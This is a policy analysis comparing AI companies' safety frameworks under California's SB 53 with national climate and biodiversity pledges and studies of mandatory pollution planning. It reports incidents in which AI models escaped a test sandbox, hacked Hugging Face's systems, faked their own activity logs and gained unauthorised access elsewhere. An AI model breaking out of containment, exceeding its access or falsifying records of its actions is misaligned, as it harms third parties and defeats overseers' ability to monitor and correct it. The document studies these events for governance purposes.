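The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing business. If so, signing may have changed little. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether companies improved because they promised to or were already doing what they promised.

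### The Seoul promise to publish

The commitments that 20 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to SB 53. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain what it would do if a model reached them, and publish a framework setting this out. Each also promised not to develop or deploy the model in extreme cases.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The other eight signatories still had not published one by November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

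Twelve of the 20 companies kept their promise to publish even though no one enforced it. The promise took little effort to keep, and anyone could check it. The twelve included the best-known American developers, the main companies SB 53 covers. The law probably doesn't reach many of the eight that didn't publish, since most are based abroad and only the largest developers have to write a framework. It therefore applies mostly to companies that were already publishing.

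It is harder to find out whether companies follow what they publish, though outsiders could see one lapse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised to share model test results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports such results.

### What the voluntary frameworks committed companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the twelve texts would commit a company to. The researchers, from the safety organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process. The researchers scored each text from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may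 consider" than for "we will". One researcher gave the first scores on all the criteria except governance, which a second scored, and two others reviewed the results.

The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored 34 percent, OpenAI's 33 and Cohere's 8. The scoring standard comes from industries that have had decades of accidents, and the researchers call it aspirational, so the comparison between companies is more informative than the low scores themselves. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Every company could therefore have strengthened its framework by copying language from its rivals, but most hadn't done so.

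The weakest part of the frameworks was the trigger, the point at which a company must do something it would rather not do. A firm trigger joins two measurable conditions. For example, if a model completes half the tasks in a certain hacking test, the company will not release it until its safeguards block 99 percent of a defined set of attacks. An outsider could check both conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

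xAI had included specific thresholds in a draft. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them in July 2025, and the final framework, which came out in August, no longer contained them.

SaferAI's ranking deserves less weight than its findings about wording. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another scoring project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 because it looked at conduct beyond the framework. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking. But the researchers published the quotations behind their scores, so readers can check where a framework says "may consider" instead of making a commitment.

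*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds many similarities among companies' frameworks. Most deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and many use similar kinds of tests. They differ on the parts that would constrain a company: where the thresholds lie, how often the company tests, and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

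### The first texts under SB 53

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to an incident.

Anthropic already had a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Stelling and colleagues knew of both and scored the May 2025 version of the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive. This is only one company, but having two documents matters because the penalty for breaking a framework applies most clearly to the one a company publishes to satisfy the act. A company that puts its more ambitious promises in another document may avoid the penalty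 for breaking them, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to those promises.

It is hard to say how many companies have complied, because each developer posts its framework on its own website and the act creates no public register. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", at a hearing covered by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The required level of detail is also unsettled. In November the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, still listed it among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

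### Grades before and after the law

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has graded the leading AI companies before and after SB 53 took effect. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts grade each company in six areas, and the institute converts the grades to the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The July 2026 edition covered nine. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) gives the July scores for the top three companies, and the table adds their scores from the previous two editions.

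| Edition | Stage of SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Before the governor signed it | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | Signed, not yet in force | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | In force for six months | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Grades changed little when the law took effect. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades had risen in the half-year before, when California passed its law and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so the two companies may have prepared early. But five companies answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time in the December edition, and better answers could raise a grade without any change in safety. The panel may also have become stricter as models became more dangerous, which would hide real progress.

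The overall score covers many things besides safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also grades each area separately. On safety frameworks, the best of the nine companies got a B−, the median grade was a D and two companies failed. The companies did better on information sharing, where the best grade was a B+ and none failed. They did worse on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more powerful AI. No company got above a D+ in that area, and six failed.

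The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models to stop them from deceiving their developers or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

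OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the safeguards weren't necessary for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown that ability in the company's tests.

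Critics objected to both steps of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

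The company wrote the rule, decided what it meant, designed the test for whether it applied and judged the result. If the company only clarified the rule, as it says, SB 53's duty to justify material changes may not apply. A court could disagree, but someone would have to bring the case. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public.

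The episode can also be seen more favourably, since outsiders could accuse OpenAI only because it had published a framework, announced the model's risk category and explained its reasoning. A company with no framework would have given them nothing to compare its conduct with. OpenAI's reading may also be what its drafters meant. One contested case can't establish that companies generally read their promises narrowly, but it does show how much room the texts leave them to do so.

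### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. Several days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that SB 53's 15-day reporting duty didn't apply to the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

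It is not clear that the act excludes the incident, because one of its categories of reportable incident requires no injury. That category covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that OpenAI's models had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception didn't apply and the incident was reportable. The agency that receives the reports disagreed. Its spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

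The high threshold was a political choice. Amendments made before SB 53 passed narrowed several categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

A lower threshold would not have fully solved the problem, because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI had been unaware of the escape until Hugging Face found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

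Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing. OpenAI's new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and one industry executive said smaller competitors would find such costs harder to bear.

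### Older powers

The letter from the fifteen attorneys general, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), shows that officials could act without a framework law. None of their states has one, and they relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, warned it not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop running such tests until it could do so safely. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

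California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta also had leverage that no other state's frontier AI law provides. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, so the company had to negotiate with Bonta's office before restructuring in 2025. The office obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The trade newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety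 and security. Most other developers were never charities and have signed no similar agreement.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignoring its own policies and deceiving the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. The state wants repayment of losses, penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the practices.

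OpenAI says it has investigated openly, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has. No court has ruled on any of this.

If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum SB 53 allows for one serious breach of a framework. It could be far higher if the judge counted each person whom OpenAI misled. But an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models could burden the company much more than either penalty.

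The suit is also relevant to the idea that companies fear investigation more than fines. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, a well-staffed prosecutor with a legal right to documents spent weeks getting little more than the public already had. Unlike with a voluntary request, the state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but the process is slow, and a company that resists can control what outsiders know in the meantime.

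A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court in September over the same intrusion, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports.

### What outsiders found when OpenAI let them in

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their report in late August. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident, the subjects a regulator would most want to know about.

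Shopifreaks reported that an outside follow-up review, done with OpenAI's cooperation, found that the intrusion was wider than the company had first disclosed. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to admit outside reviewers, so the company could set the terms. A government could similarly admit its treaty partners' experts voluntarily and on its own terms.

### Findings to carry over to states

SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, so the evidence has large gaps. No court has decided how specific a framework must be or who settles an ambiguity. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first yearly summary of incident reports until January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. All the largest American developers came under the law at once, so there is no comparable group outside it.

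The record also cannot show whether the law has made a catastrophe less likely. If the yearly chance were 5 percent and the law halved it, a year without a catastrophe would have a probability of 97.5 percent with the law and 95 percent without it. Seeing such a year would therefore hardly help us tell whether the law had reduced the risk.

The evidence does support some narrower findings, with different degrees of confidence.

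1. **Leading companies publish frameworks even when nobody can penalise them for not doing so.** Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories did. The threat of future laws may have helped, and it is unclear how far SB 53 has increased publication.
2. **Triggers stay loose.** SaferAI documented this across twelve voluntary texts, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on an ambiguous trigger after the law took effect. A legal duty to follow a framework has not been enough to make its commitments precise.
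3. **Texts share topics but not thresholds.** There is no good evidence that they are converging on the strongest provisions. SB 53's list of ten topics will make future texts look alike whether or not their substance does.
4. **A company may read its own commitment narrowly when a broader reading would hold up a release.** This rests on a single disputed case, so it is a possibility to look for among states rather than an established pattern.
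5. **Serious incidents can fall below a reporting threshold.** The Hugging Face case is clear evidence of this. Legislators set that threshold, however, so the finding concerns the design of the reporting duty more than companies' honesty about promises they wrote themselves.
6. **When the framework law doesn't fit, officials use other powers.** Attorneys general in at least 16 states did so within months. This finding depends entirely on having an enforcer with broad older laws behind it.
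7. **Outside investigators can find things that a company's own account left out, on terms the company largely sets.** This rests on one incident at OpenAI, which cooperated voluntarily, so the finding may not hold for a company, or a government, that prefers to keep investigators out.

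## What states did with pledges they set themselves

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the AI summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Parties to the Paris Agreement had a treaty duty to file their third round of climate pledges (NDCs) by the same date. Only 24 of the 195 governments had filed by early April, and 12 of the 20 companies had published by May.

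The governments kept filing, though, and about 86 percent of them had filed by November 2026. The number of companies was still 12 in November 2025.

### Late filing

The *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), published by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), lists 171 governments without a new pledge on 4 April 2025 and six that filed after the deadline, which implies that 18 were on time. The press counted only 13 on the day of the deadline. By either count, more than nine in ten governments were late.

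The treaty's first biennial transparency reports on governments' progress were due at the end of 2024. The least developed countries and small island states, about 75 in all, may file at their discretion. The other 120 governments were required to file, and about 72 of them met the deadline.

| Date | New climate pledges | First transparency reports, from governments that must file |
|---|---|---|
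| Deadline | About 18 of 195 | About 72 of 120 |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 of 195 | 83 of 120 |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 of 195 | 92 of 120 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 of 195 | No count |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 of 194 | 104 of 119 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 of 194 | 105 of 119 |

The count of pledges at the end of 2025 comes from UNDP's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026), and the 2026 rows are based on UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, gives more recent totals of 167 new pledges by 18 November 2026 and 140 transparency reports by 17 November. The second total includes reports from countries that file voluntarily. Governments failed to agree on the summit's planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), but this does not affect the counts.

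Governments were much more punctual with reports than with pledges. Penalties can't explain the difference, because neither document carries one for lateness. Reports describe the past, and civil servants in many countries had compiled emissions inventories for decades. Ministers have to settle their arguments before making a pledge, because it commits the government to future policy. They may also prefer to wait and see what other countries offer.

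The pledge deadline also seemed flexible. Days before it passed, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, told governments that it made sense to take more time for a better plan, provided they submitted it by September. Many governments instead worked towards the COP30 summit in Belém. UNDP counted 53 new pledges in November 2025 alone, the month of the summit. The summit, where leaders would face cameras and each other, seems to have prompted more governments to act than the formal deadline did.

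Lack of money and staff explains only some of the delay. Scoop's *COP30*, which carries an analysis by the campaign coalition Climate Action Network, lists nine G20 countries that had not filed by the end of September 2025. Together with the European Union, which was also late, they produced half of the world's emissions. China filed in early November, almost nine months after the deadline. Argentina and India still had not filed at the end of the year.

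The transparency reports also allow a rough comparison between governments that must file and governments that may choose. By July 2026, 88 percent of those required to file had done so, compared with 37 percent of those with a choice. The second group is much poorer, which could account for the whole difference. But the gap was smaller for pledges, which every government must file. At the end of 2025, roughly half of the second group, the poorest countries and small islands, had filed a new pledge, compared with about three-quarters of the first. The duty to file may therefore have some effect even without an enforcer, although transparency reports take more technical expertise than pledges, which would widen the gap too.

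By mid-April 2025, 109 governments had submitted at least one component of their biennial transparency reports, but only 84 had submitted the tables that track progress on their pledges, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

### Letters from the committee

The compliance committee opened a case on each of the 171 governments without a new pledge and each of the 37 that owed part or all of a transparency report, for a total of 208 cases. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, writes that 208 parties had failed in their duties, but the treaty never had that many parties.

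Each government received a notice and could explain itself. The reasons they gave included late funding, missing data, cabinet reshuffles, slow approval procedures and armed conflict. The committee urged the governments to file and reminded them that it had no power to move the deadlines. In autumn 2025 it consulted with four governments by video because it had no money to meet them in person. It also began work on a guide to sources of help.

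More than 45 governments had sent no information by October 2025. By July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, 12 had still never answered, despite several reminders. Committee members disagreed about whether to publish the names of those 12, which was the harshest measure under discussion. They decided to invite the 12 governments to a consultation first and to return to the question at the next meeting.

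By that July meeting, 126 of the 171 missing pledges had arrived. It is hard to tell how many arrived because of the committee. It wrote to every government still missing a pledge, so there is no similar group without a letter to compare them with, and the summit in Belém also put pressure on governments to submit. The committee's persistence may have mattered most for governments that nobody else was watching.

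Committee members disagree about what the duty to file a pledge requires. The Paris Agreement calls for "successive" pledges, and some members think a new pledge must run to a later date than the old one. Others think it could improve on the old one in some different way. The committee counted all 195 governments as compliant in 2025 with the separate duty to maintain a pledge, because each had an earlier pledge that still covered the current period.

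Checking the contents of the reports takes longer still. Experts had completed 112 reviews by November 2026. In July the committee was still working out which departures from the reporting rules count as "significant and persistent".

### What the pledges contain

Governments have put numbers in their pledges more often than AI companies, whose frameworks seldom defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. PreventionWeb's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* summarises a UN synthesis of 168 pledges in which 94 percent of parties gave a quantified target for limiting emissions.

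A target is more informative if it covers the whole economy, since a country could otherwise cut emissions from power stations while those from farms and factories grew. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) puts the share of economy-wide targets at 80 percent, and UNDP puts it at over 75 percent in the new round. The two figures cover different groups of countries, and UNDP counted only targets for 2035, so they don't show a decline. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) offers a better comparison because it covers both the previous and new pledges of the same 64 early filers. Economy-wide targets appeared in 81 percent of their previous pledges and 89 percent of their new ones.

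The numbers are still hard to compare. Every pledge in the 2023 synthesis covered carbon dioxide, but only 91 percent covered methane and 54 percent covered hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful warming gases used in refrigeration. Baselines also vary, sometimes within a single pledge. Barbados, which UNDP presents as a success story, promises emissions 70 percent below a forecast for 2030 and 45 percent below their 2008 level by 2035. No one can tell which target is tougher without knowing the forecast.

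China's new pledge is its first to cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. The target is to cut emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, but the pledge does not give the level of the peak, so a higher peak allows higher emissions in 2035. A 10 percent cut would leave 12.6 billion tonnes if emissions peak at 14 billion, and 13.5 billion if they peak at 15 billion.

Conditions add to the difficulty, since about two-thirds of the 64 early pledges had parts that depended on outside money or other support. Just over half of the governments estimated the total cost of their needs, at nearly $2 trillion combined, and they expected more than $1 trillion of that from abroad. If the support never arrives, a government can miss the conditional part without breaking its pledge, and donors can reply that it never had a credible plan to spend the money. A company under SB 53 could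 also make a safeguard conditional, for example on rivals adopting it, but the company could less easily blame someone else for not funding the safeguard.

NDC Partnership's *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle* assesses 54 new pledges and finds that governments improved most in how they prepared them. Somalia, for example, involved five federal ministries and more than 700 stakeholder groups. Nearly all 54 governments improved the technical basis of their pledges by modelling emissions scenarios and accounting for emissions better. Robust economic modelling remained rare, and few governments weighed the costs of their measures against the benefits. NDC Partnership helps its members write pledges, as UNDP does for many developing countries, so both have a reason to see progress. Still, a duty to write something down could plausibly lead governments to prepare better, even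 without an enforcer.

### Whether later pledges were stronger

UNDP concludes that the Paris "ratchet", the expectation that each pledge will go further than the last, is working, though not fast enough. It reports that forecasts made before the treaty put 2035 emissions 20 to 48 percent above their 2019 level, while the pledges it examined would bring them to about 12 percent below that level.

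That comparison can't isolate the effect of the pledges, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade, and governments would have used more of them without any treaty. The treaty may have helped lower their prices by signalling future demand, but we can't tell by how much from the pledges alone.

The latest round looks weaker. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, the 154 countries' pledges in the UN's 2026 synthesis would together cut global emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if conditional targets are included. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent from 2019 levels. The UN Environment Programme is somewhat more optimistic, estimating that national plans deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries'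 climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, reaches a similar conclusion in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). If every government met its targets for 2030 and 2035, the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100. That projection is the same as before the new round of pledges, even though most governments wrote new pledge documents and many wrote better ones.

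A government can also weaken a pledge without appearing to. In 2015 Brazil promised to cut its emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Its 2020 update kept the 43 percent but raised the estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. This raised the 2030 limit from about 1.2 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion. Scientists do revise old inventories for good reasons, but Brazil could still have kept the same limit in tonnes, and it lowered the limit in 2023. Outsiders noticed the 2020 change immediately because Brazil had published both the percentage and the baseline.

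### Meeting an easy target

A state can meet a pledge to cut emissions even if its emissions rise. In the 2023 update to its pledge, Türkiye promised that its 2030 emissions would be 41 percent below a forecast of what they would otherwise be. The forecast was about 1,180 million tonnes, which put the target at about 695 million. Türkiye emitted about 564 million tonnes in 2021, so it could emit 23 percent more than that in 2030 and still meet its pledge.

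If a country with the same starting point promised to halve its actual emissions, to 282 million tonnes, but cut them only to 338 million, it would have broken its pledge. Its emissions would still be less than half of what Türkiye's target allows, yet a table of kept and broken promises would wrongly rank it below Türkiye.

Türkiye was one of six G20 members that the UN's *Emissions Gap Report 2019* projected would meet their pledges at the time with policies already in place. Three of the six, India, Russia and Türkiye, were heading for emissions more than 15 percent below their targets. Seven others, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, needed further action to meet theirs. Climate Action Tracker ignores a country's target if it would allow more emissions than the group already expects from the country's policies, and uses the expected emissions instead.

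The group also projects warming of 2.7°C under current policies, only 0.1°C more than if governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035. Together, the pledges require little beyond what governments are already doing, so meeting them at a high rate would be unimpressive.

Loosely worded company frameworks are just as easy to keep. With climate pledges, though, an outsider can usually estimate the gap between the target and the likely outcome.

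### National biodiversity plans

A second treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, produced much the same record as the climate pledges, so the pattern may not be specific to climate policy, where every government has to deal with fossil fuels. The convention has 196 parties, not including the United States. Each party must have a national strategy for conserving nature but chooses most of the contents itself.

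In 2010 governments agreed 20 global biodiversity targets and asked each other to update their plans by the end of 2015. Sixty-nine parties had done so by the deadline, and 170 by July 2020, according to *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), a report by the convention's secretariat. The July 2020 total is 87 percent of parties, almost the same share as for the latest climate pledges.

A new set of global targets followed in 2022, with updated plans due by a summit in Cali, Colombia, in October 2024. By the time the summit closed, only 44 parties had submitted full plans, and 119 had submitted a shorter list of national targets, which was also an option. In early 2025, journalists from the Guardian and a partner outlet read the submissions of 137 countries and found that 70 did not commit to protecting 30 percent of land and sea by 2030, the best-known of the global targets.

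The 2020 report also distinguishes whether governments were on course to meet their national targets from how ambitious those targets were. Governments rated 37 percent of their own targets as on course to be met or exceeded, though the true share may have been lower because they were rating themselves. Only 23 percent of the national targets closely matched the global ones, and only about a tenth both matched and were on course. The world fully achieved none of the 20 global targets.

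In this case, governments agreed on common goals before writing their plans, yet most set national targets that fell short of those goals. Proposals that would combine self-set AI pledges with shared global goals could face the same problem.

### The United States leaves

The United States was among the few countries to meet the February 2025 deadline. The Biden administration filed its pledge in December 2024, promising to cut emissions 61 to 66 percent below their 2005 level by 2035. In January 2025 President Trump returned to office and gave notice that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, which it did on 27 January 2026. The country had previously left in November 2020 and rejoined under Biden in February 2021.

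Filing on time looks like a poor test of a state's commitment to a treaty. The United States filed its pledge on time, but the filing date couldn't show whether the next government would want the treaty. China, by contrast, filed late and stayed in.

In April 2025, before the exit took effect, the United States did not send the UN the annual greenhouse gas inventory required by the older climate convention of 1992. An environmental group obtained the inventory under US freedom-of-information law and published it, so the figures still became public. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave the 1992 convention as well.

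The withdrawal also helped lower the UN's projected cut in emissions by 2035, from the 10 percent expected a year earlier to 6 percent. The earlier figure had relied partly on guesses about pledges countries had not yet submitted. By July 2026, no other country had left, and the agreement had 194 parties, one fewer than before. The treaty survived one large departure, but that is easier with over 190 remaining members than it would be in a treaty among a handful of AI powers.

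### What governments have pledged on AI

Governments have made few pledges on AI itself, and those are recent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not create a way to verify compliance or require reporting on it.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A channel lets a government report an incident but does not by itself oblige it to. Without a definition of an incident and a reporting deadline like those in SB 53, each government would decide which incidents to report, and would probably withhold any that revealed a military weakness. A further statement in November 2026 concerned human control of military decisions. Neither commitment appears to come with regular public reports like those under the Paris Agreement.

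The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, includes a reporting duty. A country that joins must declare how it will deal with risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's rules to them directly or by taking other measures. It must report on its implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that. This structure is fairly close to a self-set pledge with a procedural duty attached. But China has not signed the convention, which also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Those exclusions could cover much of what other countries would most want to know.

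### Which company patterns reappear

Governments, like leading AI companies, often publish documents that no one can punish them for withholding. They took longer than the companies and were late despite their legal duty, but a larger share of them eventually published. Yearly summits, repeated letters and paid help with drafting supported the climate process. UN agencies supported 61 of the 128 governments that had filed by the end of 2025. A treaty without this support might do worse.

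As with the companies' frameworks, states' climate and biodiversity plans became more alike in structure and topics, but some still promised more than others. This finding is better supported than most because it appears under two treaties and among companies, which are subject to quite different laws.

The finding that company frameworks are vague applies only partly to states' pledges. Most national climate pledges contain a number, whereas most company frameworks lack a firm trigger. The most likely reason is that governments had a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and agreed methods for counting it. Governments still used the flexibility they had over baselines and conditions. There is no agreed unit for catastrophic risk from AI, so national AI pledges would probably resemble the companies' loose texts more than the numerical targets under the Paris Agreement.

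There is only weak evidence that governments read their pledges as narrowly as OpenAI was accused of doing. The closest example is Brazil's baseline, which Brazil changed openly. Two of the company findings have no counterpart under the Paris Agreement. The agreement doesn't require governments to report sudden incidents, so we can't learn from it whether they would let serious ones fall below a reporting threshold. It also has no officials who can use older, broader powers when the main rules don't fit, as the attorneys general did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

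Outsiders can also catch errors in climate reports without a government's help, because researchers estimate emissions from fuel sales, trade records and satellite readings. In 2021 the Washington Post compared countries' reports with independent estimates and found a gap of 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes a year, much of it due to different rules for counting forests and land. Governments know that others can check their reports this way.

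A government reporting on AI would face much less of this pressure. Satellites can locate a large data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do. But outsiders may be unable to detect a skipped safety test or the theft of model weights. The Paris record may therefore overstate how honest unenforced reporting on AI would be.

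## Statistical studies of investors, lenders and mandatory planning

Older duties to plan and disclose offer good comparison groups, which SB 53 and the Paris Agreement lack. Some American factories had to write pollution plans while similar factories in other states did not, and some mine owners had to show investors their safety records while their competitors did not. Studies of these duties help separate the effect of writing a document from the effect of outsiders reacting to it.

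### Factories that had to write plans

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied toxic-chemical laws that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. Each factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but it generally did not have to carry out the resulting plan. In Massachusetts, the full plan stayed at the factory and outsiders saw only a summary.

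Bennear used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare changes at plants under a planning law with changes over the same years at plants in states without one. Plants under the laws released roughly 30 percent less than the comparison predicted. If releases at a typical plant elsewhere fell from 100,000 pounds to 80,000, a similar plant with a planning duty would have fallen to about 56,000. The plants with plans were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for instance by switching to a less toxic solvent. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, and then Bennear could no longer detect it.

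This design rules out causes that affected factories everywhere, such as recessions, federal rules or better equipment. It can't fully rule out that the 14 states were tightening other policies at the same time. Plants also report their own releases, to a federal register they can leave once their use of a chemical falls below a threshold. Bennear later estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants leaving the register this way.

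The effect probably fades because a company writing its first plan for a factory finds the cheap improvements, such as fixing a tank that leaks purchased solvent, and has fewer left to find in later plans. Planning can work this way without any action by regulators, investors or journalists, so this is one of the few ways a duty to write plans could help governments as much as companies. That benefit is consistent with the better emissions modelling that many governments did for their latest climate pledges.

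But it works only where the safer choice is also cheaper. An AI developer that fixes weak security around its model weights protects its own property. A developer that delays a release by three months for more testing gains much less, and a government that holds back a military system may think it gains nothing. The effect Bennear found lasted six years, so even a clear improvement in SB 53's first year could be gone by 2032.

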